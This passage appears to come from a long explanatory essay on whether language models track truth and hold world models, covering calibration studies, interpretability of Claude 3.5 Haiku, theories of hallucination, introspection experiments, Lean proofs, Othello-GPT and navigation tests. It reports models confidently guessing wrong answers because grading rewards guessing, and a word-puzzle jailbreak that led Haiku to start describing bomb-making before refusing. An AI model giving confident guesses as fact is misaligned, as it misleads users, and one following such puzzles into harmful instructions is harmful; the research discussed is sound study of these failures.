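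Such estimates are most useful if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated at 80% are correct. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it became fairly well calibrated. On questions with short answers, calibration also improved when the prompt included five of the model's own attempts at the same question. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of small models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

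Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question and used the proportion of correct ones as the target. They measured how often a question the model could answer scored higher than one it couldn't, where 0.5 is chance. The largest model reached 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems. To test whether the predictions only reflected how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two similarly capable models trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

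These results show that a model has information about the quality of its answers and can report it when asked. Users don't ask for it in ordinary conversation, so they see only the answer.

### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that operates without a prompt requesting it. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, by building a substitute network whose units, called features, respond to recognisable things such as a topic or a type of request. They traced which features influenced an output, then tested their explanation by changing the same features in the original model.

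Given the unfinished text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". When asked in a conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it had no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features was active during the conversation. The chat format alone seems to activate these features, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball". Haiku therefore declines by default unless it recognises the subject.

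The interventions mostly supported this account. Boosting the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them during the question about Jordan sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism, and say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

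The mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson.

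This check tests whether the subject is familiar, and it happens before the model has produced an answer. Karpathy's name passes, but the model doesn't test the title it then gives in a comparable way. The same check would let through "Edinburgh is in Wales", because Edinburgh is familiar. If other models work this way, they should invent facts most often about subjects whose names they have seen many times but whose details they have barely learned.

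Haiku can also react to what it has already written. In another of the study's examples, a word puzzle led it to spell out "BOMB" and begin explaining how to make one. Features for a request to make a bomb became active only once the model had written "To make a bomb". It finished the sentence, then began the next with "However" and refused. Although this example concerns harm rather than truth, the model could be similarly late to correct a false statement, since the grammar of a half-finished sentence makes it more likely to complete it.

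### Why a base model has to guess

Haiku's guess about pickleball is what one would expect from pretraining, because sentences of that form usually end with a sport. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

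Their proof links writing true statements to judging them. Suppose we divide all plausible statements on some subject into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In a test they call Is-It-Valid, half the examples come from the training text, which the theorem assumes contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test. We count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. The theorem says that

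rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if the model's total were too high or too low, scaling the probabilities of all these statements down or up would reduce its penalty.

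An invented example has 1,000 people with 365 possible birthdays each. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. The model has learned 500 of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements a probability of 1 in 1,000. For each of the other 500 people, it spreads the probability evenly over the year, which gives every date 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold. On the test, the model therefore accepts the 500 birthdays it has learned and rejects everything else. It is wrong about half of the true statements and none of the false ones, so it makes mistakes on 25% of the test. Here δ is zero, and by the theorem at least 2 × 0.25 − 1,000/364,000, or 49.7%, of the birthdays the model writes must be wrong. The actual figure is 49.9% rather than 50%, because the model occasionally guesses right.

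The reason is that the probabilities a model assigns must add up to one. If the model gives a true statement too little probability, most of the missing probability goes to false statements, and the model will sometimes write those.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate from the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses an idea from Alan Turing. If many species in a sample of birds appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, contains an earlier version of this result that did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

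Models also make errors when they aren't missing any facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes individual letters hard to identify. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer. In this case, a model could check the answer without new information.

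The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database and a calculator that otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a program avoids errors by giving up on matching the training text, which base models are trained to match. A base model that rarely writes falsehoods must do well on Is-It-Valid, so its probabilities must largely separate valid statements from invalid ones, which sceptics need to explain. But the researcher applies the threshold to those probabilities, and the theorem doesn't require the model to use the distinction to catch its own mistakes.

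### Whether guessing is shameless

Post-training teaches models to say "I don't know" to some extent, as with Haiku and Michael Batkin. Kalai and colleagues think that the way developers grade models encourages guessing instead. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

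They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 80% confidence should then answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one with 70% confidence should decline, because its expected score is −0.2 points.

According to *Worth Reading* (2026), a blog post that summarises his argument, the writer Scott Alexander thinks that "hallucinations" are really "shameless guesses", because training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. The post equates such guesses with bullshit. That seems wrong if "bullshit" is meant in Frankfurt's sense, since a student who guesses in an exam does care which answer is right.

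One objection from readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, was that training does penalise wrong answers. This is true of pretraining, where a model that doesn't know a birthday does best by spreading its probability over the year. The false confidence appears when the software picks one date and the result reads like a statement of fact. Alexander's description fits post-training better, where the reward treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same. Another reader pointed out that many exams penalise guessing, and a zoology examiner reported deducting 0.3 points for a wrong answer. These examples support the proposal from Kalai and colleagues more than they count against Alexander.

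Another objection was that "guess" implies that the guesser knows it is guessing. Some readers preferred "confabulation", the term for when some patients with brain damage produce false memories and sincerely believe them. One noted that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person can't tell them apart, so an internal difference between true and false doesn't show that a system knows which is which.

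The evidence suggests that models sometimes resemble a confabulating patient and sometimes a bluffing student. When Haiku named the wrong paper for Karpathy, the features that usually signal a known answer were active, so it was closer to the patient. But a model that gives an answer and then, when asked, gives it a 20% chance of being right has information that it didn't use. Reinforcement learning seems to hide some of this information without destroying it. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly overconfident, but a fixed adjustment that made its probabilities more even, the same on three different tests, largely restored its calibration.

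### Words put in a model's mouth

A model can check a word against what it was about to say only if it had planned something to say. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of such planning when the model Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they examined.

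*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models use such plans to recognise their own words. The experiment relies on prefilling, in which a user or researcher writes the start of the model's reply. Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said it was an accident.

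Lindsey then added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations from before the inserted reply. The pattern was computed by recording the activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. With this change, the model more often accepted "bread" as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. Adding the pattern after the reply, during the question about it, did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to use its activations from before the word appeared, rather than just rereading the conversation to judge whether the word fits.

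In a separate experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, models had to say whether someone had planted a thought in their activations and, if so, which one. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the thought was planted at the best layer and strength. The publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, extended the work on inserted words to an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting, but began its reply with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Across five subjects, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the information the model had stored while reading the request with information from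 a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own subject, replacing the stored information could also make it report an insertion that had never happened, for all eight subjects tested.

The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with its stored plan only when someone asks, not while it writes. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no explicit way of telling their own words from a third party's. Later models can tell the difference, but apparently they don't check routinely.

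Models also respond to their own text in a more automatic way. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave each of five models the answers that all five had written to the same questions. Each model's next-word probabilities were less spread out after its own text than after any other model's. Llama showed no such difference before post-training. Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how surprising the latest word was, since boosting this signal made the next predictions less certain. Such a signal registers an unexpected word whether or not the word is false.

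Critics doubt that these experiments show a model monitoring its own states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated the test for planted thoughts and added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic but left its activations unchanged. The open models Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could detect planted thoughts, but they often reported one in the new condition too. They couldn't tell the two cases apart even when the prompt offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is odd without having access to what was done to their activations.

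In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) also reproduced the detection of planted thoughts in large open models, but the models often couldn't say what the thought was and tended to name common, concrete things instead. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts, with the best results when the model was acting as the Assistant. Lindsey is also an author of that study, so the critical replications are more independent evidence.

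Singh and colleagues didn't test the experiment with inserted words, which is harder to explain by general oddness because planting the pattern for the word after the reply has little effect. The planted pattern could still make "bread" less odd given what came before. A simple comparison between a word and an earlier state is enough to catch inserted words, and the model wouldn't need to represent that state as its own intention.

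But both versions test where the words came from, not whether they are true. If the model planned to write that Edinburgh is in Wales, the word "Wales" matches the plan and passes. People also have to judge where words came from when they try to remember whether they said something or only heard it.

### Proofs and calculations

The strictest outside check on a model's work comes from mathematics. People and language models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

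Lean accepts a step in a proof only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted, no matter how plausible the step looks or how many textbooks contain it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that this lets researchers trust mathematics produced by AI. A model can also use Lean while it works, by submitting a draft and rewriting the lines that Lean rejects.

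Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so people have to. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. If somebody mistakenly wrote a version that covered only a region where the function has no zeros, Lean would accept an easy but worthless proof of it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes writing the necessary definitions and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

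Physics has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers usually compare a model's answer with a human-written solution. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that these solutions can be wrong. Experts audited answers that six physics benchmarks had marked as wrong and found that the benchmark was at fault in 63% of cases. In many of these, the model's solution was correct and the reference solution was wrong.

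These cases bear on whether models track truth or only common opinion. A model that is right where the reference solution is wrong can't be repeating that solution, though it may have read the correct answer elsewhere. The cases also show a weakness in training on rewards, which penalises correct answers if the developer grades them against a faulty solution.

Tools seem to help models less with conceptual errors than with calculation errors. A program can evaluate an integral correctly without revealing that it was the wrong integral for the physics. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, compares 209 pairs of answers that models gave with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75.

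Web search has a similar limit. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's estimated probability of knowing an answer rose when the prompt included a relevant source. But when a search finds nothing useful, a grading scheme that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. Search also doesn't help a model count the letters in a word.

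### Whose check it is

A sceptic could say that Lean does the checking, not the language model. Lean contains no part of the model and would reject the same false step from a student. On this view, a language model with a proof checker is like a careless author with a good editor. The books contain fewer mistakes, but the author is no more careful than before. If developers have also arranged for every draft to go through the checker, then they, rather than the model, are deferring to an outside authority.

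The other side can reply that people check things in a similar way. Bob would settle the question about Burundi with an atlas he didn't write, and few mathematicians could verify a long proof without paper. We say that Bob checked, because he chose to look and would have changed his answer if the atlas had contradicted it. Likewise, if a chatbot's network sends a claim to a tool and revises the claim when the tool rejects it, the comparison takes place within the chatbot as a whole.

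The second view is more convincing, provided that the network can determine when to use the tool and how far to rely on it. An author who accepts every change an editor makes, including the wrong ones, isn't checking anything. Neither is a model that copies the first search result, or one that treats Lean's approval as proof of a theorem without checking whether the formal statement expresses that theorem correctly.

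Researchers could test this by giving a model a faulty tool, such as a calculator that occasionally returns a wrong product or a proof checker that approves an obvious falsehood, and seeing whether it detects the errors. A model that passed along every wrong result would have replaced one unchecked source with another. If it redid the calculation by a different method, or pointed out that the result couldn't be right, it would be using what it knows to check the tool.

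## World models in systems trained on words, moves and routes

A model that notices when a calculator is wrong must have another way of getting the answer. It might have memorised many sums, or it might have a general method. It is similarly unclear whether language models have models of the world. This question is hard to settle with a chatbot, because nobody can write down the whole world that its training text describes. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits, where they know the true state at every step.

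### A board that nobody described

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of their own. The trapped discs change colour. A move that traps nothing is illegal, so whether a player may use a square depends on the colours of the discs on many other squares.

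Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and the network learned to predict the next one. The researchers gave it no information about the board or about discs changing colour. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another version without games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That version's error rate was 0.02%.

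The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. More flexible probes got only 1.7% wrong at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They then compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the network's most probable moves, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as a mistake. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the network had no similar games to copy.

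The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was not impressed at first because, as she explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the activations might have held only a compressed list of the moves so far. A flexible probe could then have learned to work out the board from that list, even if the model had not.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg answered this objection by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had reached only about 75%.

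The labels matter because the players alternate. Suppose the network stores +1 for the current player's squares and −1 for the opponent's. When Black is to move, +1 means black, and on the next turn it means white. To get the colour, a probe would have to multiply the stored number by another number that records whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this, because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

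The linear code also made the intervention simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. The predictions then contained 0.10 mistakes on average, compared with 2.72 without the change. Mitchell was persuaded that the network encodes the board after trying with collaborators to disprove the finding and failing. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports that all of them learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar.

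Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board. This complicates the view that it works out the board first and then uses it to find the legal moves. Late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that it combines the two methods.

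### Many small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report by researchers in a training programme under Nanda, describes finding many local rules that the model uses to compute the board. In 2024 the researchers looked for an algorithm that replays the game the way a programmer's code probably would, by placing a disc and flipping the trapped ones for every move.

One rule shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player takes A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. The rule is wrong on some boards, and later layers then have to correct the result. The researchers also counted 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, and found neurons that detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because nobody can play in a corner at the start. The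 researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the rules.

Some readers of the report replied that a transformer could hardly compute the board any other way. A game can last 60 moves, each depending on the board left by the previous one, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, which earlier layers can't access. Another reader imagined an ordinary program that checks the squares one after another. If a machine ran all the checks at once, an observer would see many small, seemingly unrelated calculations, even though a short program had generated them.

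This is a good reply, and it suggests a further test. If the rule for A4 reappears in shifted form for A3 and A5, a short description could generate the whole collection, and calling it a bag would be misleading. If each square has its own unrelated rules, Mitchell is right to doubt that the network's knowledge is abstract, and we shouldn't expect that knowledge to carry over to a 10 × 10 board. In either case, the rules concern how the network computes the board, and the interventions had already shown that it uses the result.

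### Two ways to reach the same junction

A collection of rules could still add up to a coherent model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a way to check this from a network's predictions alone. Their tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as this town with four junctions and two-way streets:

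```
A ─── B
│     │
C ─── D
```

A driver can get from A to D by going east and then south, or south and then east. Two drivers who took these different routes to D and are heading for the same destination should have the same continuations open to them, such as "north, west" or "west, north". A network fails this same-state test if it allows a continuation after one route but not the other. Networks almost never give a turn a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers count a turn as allowed if its probability is above 1%.

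The other test uses histories that lead to different places. Going east from A leads to B, where the driver can turn west or south. Going south from A leads to C, where the driver can turn north or east. West and south are therefore possible at B but not at C. Suppose the network wrongly allows a turn west at C as well. Only "south" then distinguishes B from C in its predictions, so the network has recovered one of the two differences and its recall is 0.5. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that really exist.

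A single turn is enough to tell any two junctions apart in this town, but in other systems one move often can't distinguish two states, and then checking only the next move can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

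A realistic test used the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between such points, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. At least 96% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of those from the first network were the shortest possible.

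| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current junction | Same-state test | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The older measures, in the second and third columns, suggest that all three networks had learned the map, but the new ones suggest that none had learned all of it. The network trained on random walks would have scored 100% on the same-state test if the researchers had looked only one turn ahead.

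They also drew the map that this network's routes implied. Their program started from the real junctions and invented a street only when no real one fit the route. The resulting map included streets labelled "northwest" that faced east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional slips don't explain this, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

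The problem became clear when the researchers forced the network to take detours. At each turn, they had a small chance of replacing the network's choice with another legal turn, always leaving some way to reach the destination. When that chance was 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%. Its training examples averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance per turn should affect roughly a third of routes. One detour was therefore usually enough to make a route invalid. When the chance was 10%, only 8% of routes were valid.

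MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that detours caused all the navigation models to fail. This overstates the problem for the network trained on random walks, which still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced at random. That network failed the same-state test for half the states, so a network can be incoherent by this strict standard and still navigate well.

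The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the same tests. It scored 0.98 on the same-state test and at least 0.99 on both parts of the other, so its local rules do form a coherent whole. A version trained on about 110,000 championship games scored 0.00 on the same-state test, and detours ruined its games almost as quickly as they ruined the taxi routes. In MIT's account, Keyon Vafa attributes the difference to random players making the bad moves that champions avoid, so that their games expose a network to everything the rules allow.

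### Planets without gravity

A network can also be coherent within its task and still lack the kind of model that would help with another one. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained that shape and applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer's model would be more like Kepler's or Newton's after training on 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

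The test was to see what the network made of a small amount of new information. The researchers trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. If the network's predictions relied on this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to fill in the rest. Its answers were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's answers for five different samples of solar systems. It found five different laws, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same program recovered Newton's law from the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

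Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They took a transformer trained on Othello, trained it further on a few boards with random yes-or-no labels, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different sequences of moves that led to the same board. It scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained transformer scored 0.71, so having learned to play Othello didn't help. In a related experiment, they trained a network of another design to output the board. When it got the board wrong, its board often still had the correct legal moves. These networks seem to rely mainly on which moves are legal when they learn from new examples, even though probes can read almost the whole board from Othello-GPT.

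The orbit result may reflect the network's design more than prediction itself. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens. The input didn't show that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501, and the network learned only a rough version of this order during training. Without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances, let alone forces. They gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

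They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough for Newton's method. If **r** is the planet's position, **a** its acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions contained an almost exact linear code for the force, so it resembled Newton's account of orbits. A network given 100 positions represented the force less precisely but had an almost exact code for the dimensions of the ellipse. It resembled Kepler's account and made better long-range predictions.

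The Newtonian result is slightly less impressive than it looks. The same formula makes each component of the acceleration a weighted sum of the two positions the network receives and the one it has to predict, so a linear probe could recover the components of the force from any activations that held all three positions. The overall strength of the force would be harder for the probe to recover, but the network represented that accurately too.

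Liu and colleagues think only the Newtonian network has grasped the mechanism, and speculate that only such a network could cope with situations unlike its training data. But by Craik's standard the other network also has a model, since its internal structure matches the shape of the orbit, which is what the task requires. The difference would appear if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, because Kepler's ellipse would no longer apply, while Newton's method would need only one number changed.

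### Maps, orreries and simulators

Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, and researchers have found maps in them that are among the closest parallels to Othello-GPT's board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2 models. Word counts alone contain a rough map of fictional places as well as real ones. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, whose title states that *The Lord of the Rings* "encodes the spatial structure of Middle Earth". A language model could presumably learn a map of Middle-earth in much the same way as a map of Europe, and neither map would show whether the place is real.

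The taxi experiment also shows that a probe for location proves little about whether a neural network represents the routes between places. A probe could find the current junction more than 90% of the time in networks whose implied street maps didn't fit together.

Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas, that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table contains only stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell places the geographical knowledge of language models at the level of maps. Their ability to track who is doing what in a story might reach the level of an orrery, but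 Mitchell knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators in these models.

Mitchell concludes that claims of abstract world models in language models are "not yet supported by strong evidence". Large networks can store an enormous number of specific rules, which can look like understanding until a sufficiently new situation comes up. People can't store as many, and Mitchell suspects that our limited memory and energy force us to form more general models.

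Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes nearly the opposite view. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he says that training text "is actually a projection of the world" and that a network that learns to predict it acquires a compressed, usable representation of the world and its people. Levinstein is more moderate and expects partial world models to work alongside shallow rules.

An experiment by Charles Jin, described in Communications of the ACM, supports the moderate view. Jin trained a language model on short programs that steer a simulated robot, together with their inputs and outputs. The model first produced gibberish, then grammatical programs that did the wrong thing. About three quarters of the way through training, it began to write correct programs for more than 90% of prompts. A probe of the model could read which way the robot was facing. To check that the probe wasn't working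 this out itself, Jin changed the meanings of the commands and tested whether the probe could follow the new meanings. It couldn't, so the information had apparently come from the language model.

Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It passed this same-state test only 21% of the time, which is an overestimate because the researchers tried only five further clues for each pair.

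Levinstein's view fits these results best. Mitchell is right that success at a task doesn't establish an abstract model, but Othello-GPT's score on random games shows that a network can be almost perfectly coherent if its training covers everything the rules allow. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, because people mostly describe sensible actions and seldom describe what happens after pointless ones. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks may partly fill this gap, since the model makes its own mistakes and learns from the results.

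### Current models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody can apply the taxi tests to everything a chatbot has learned. Each broader test provides evidence about one of the criteria for a world model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency, the closest of these to coherence. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

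Random slips would produce a similar drop, so the drop need not indicate incoherence. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, since 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89. If the same model's errors came from being unable to count mugs, it would fail whole families, and its consistency score would be closer to 97%. The best models also succeeded at least once in every family. Their errors therefore look more like the random mistakes that Vafa and colleagues inserted into correct routes than like errors caused by a map with impossible streets. Some other models were far less reliable, with consistency scores as low as 19%.

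Kelly and colleagues also found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. A system that misses the steam above a mug may still have a good world model of mugs and steam, because the error occurred before the system used it.

Forecasting is a useful test of the criterion of prediction because the answer doesn't exist yet when the model makes its forecast. A system that matched professional forecasters on questions about world events could hardly be repeating what people had already written.

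A forecasting system could still rely on general patterns, such as how often governments miss their own deadlines, without simulating how events unfold. Most forecasts also average over what people might do. For example, a forecast of whether a full kettle in a kitchen will boil includes the chance that nobody switches it on. A better test of a world model would be to ask for pairs of forecasts, one assuming that a central bank raises interest rates and one assuming that it doesn't, and then check the forecast whose assumption came true.

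Controlling a robot requires predicting what each action will do. If a language model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks and succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts, this would be evidence that what the model had learned could guide action outside text, at least in simulation.

Ten tasks can't establish that the robot is competent enough for the theorem by Richens and colleagues to apply, which says that one can recover a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently competent agent. If a perfect controller would always succeed, a success rate of 64% would loosen the theorem's bound on the error by only 25%, but the agent would have to be that successful at every goal the theorem covers, including very long ones. Moving an object while the robot is reaching for it, the equivalent of a detour, would be more informative. A robot that relied on a fixed routine would probably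 miss the object, while one that kept comparing its predictions with what happened could reach again.

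## World models in image and video generators

A robot that reaches for a cup in the wrong place has clearly made a mistake. Mistakes in a generated picture are harder to define, because a picture is not a claim about anything until someone uses it as a record.

### Three ways for a picture to be right

Suppose a user asks for a photograph of a penguin on the steps of Edinburgh Castle at sunset. The generated image can match the prompt by showing a penguin rather than a puffin. It can also be consistent with physical law, if the penguin's shadow falls away from the sun. Or it can show something that happened, which would require a real penguin on the real steps. An image can easily meet some of these standards and not others. This one might meet the first two even if no penguin has ever been there, while an image of a stream flowing uphill can match its prompt only by violating physical law.

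Even agreement with physical law is hard to judge from one picture. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) examines only whether the visible cues in an image agree with one another under stated assumptions about the scene. Two shadows pointing in different directions are physically inconsistent if the sun is the only light, but a lamp outside the frame could explain them. Physical consistency in a still picture is therefore a kind of coherence, which an imaginary scene can also have.

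Whether a picture shows something that happened depends on how the picture was made, so better image quality can't make a generator's output a record of real events. The network might still represent some subjects as real and others as invented. One could look for this distinction by training a probe on the network's activations to tell captions that say "photograph" from captions that say "drawing". The probe would probably succeed, but it might be detecting only style.

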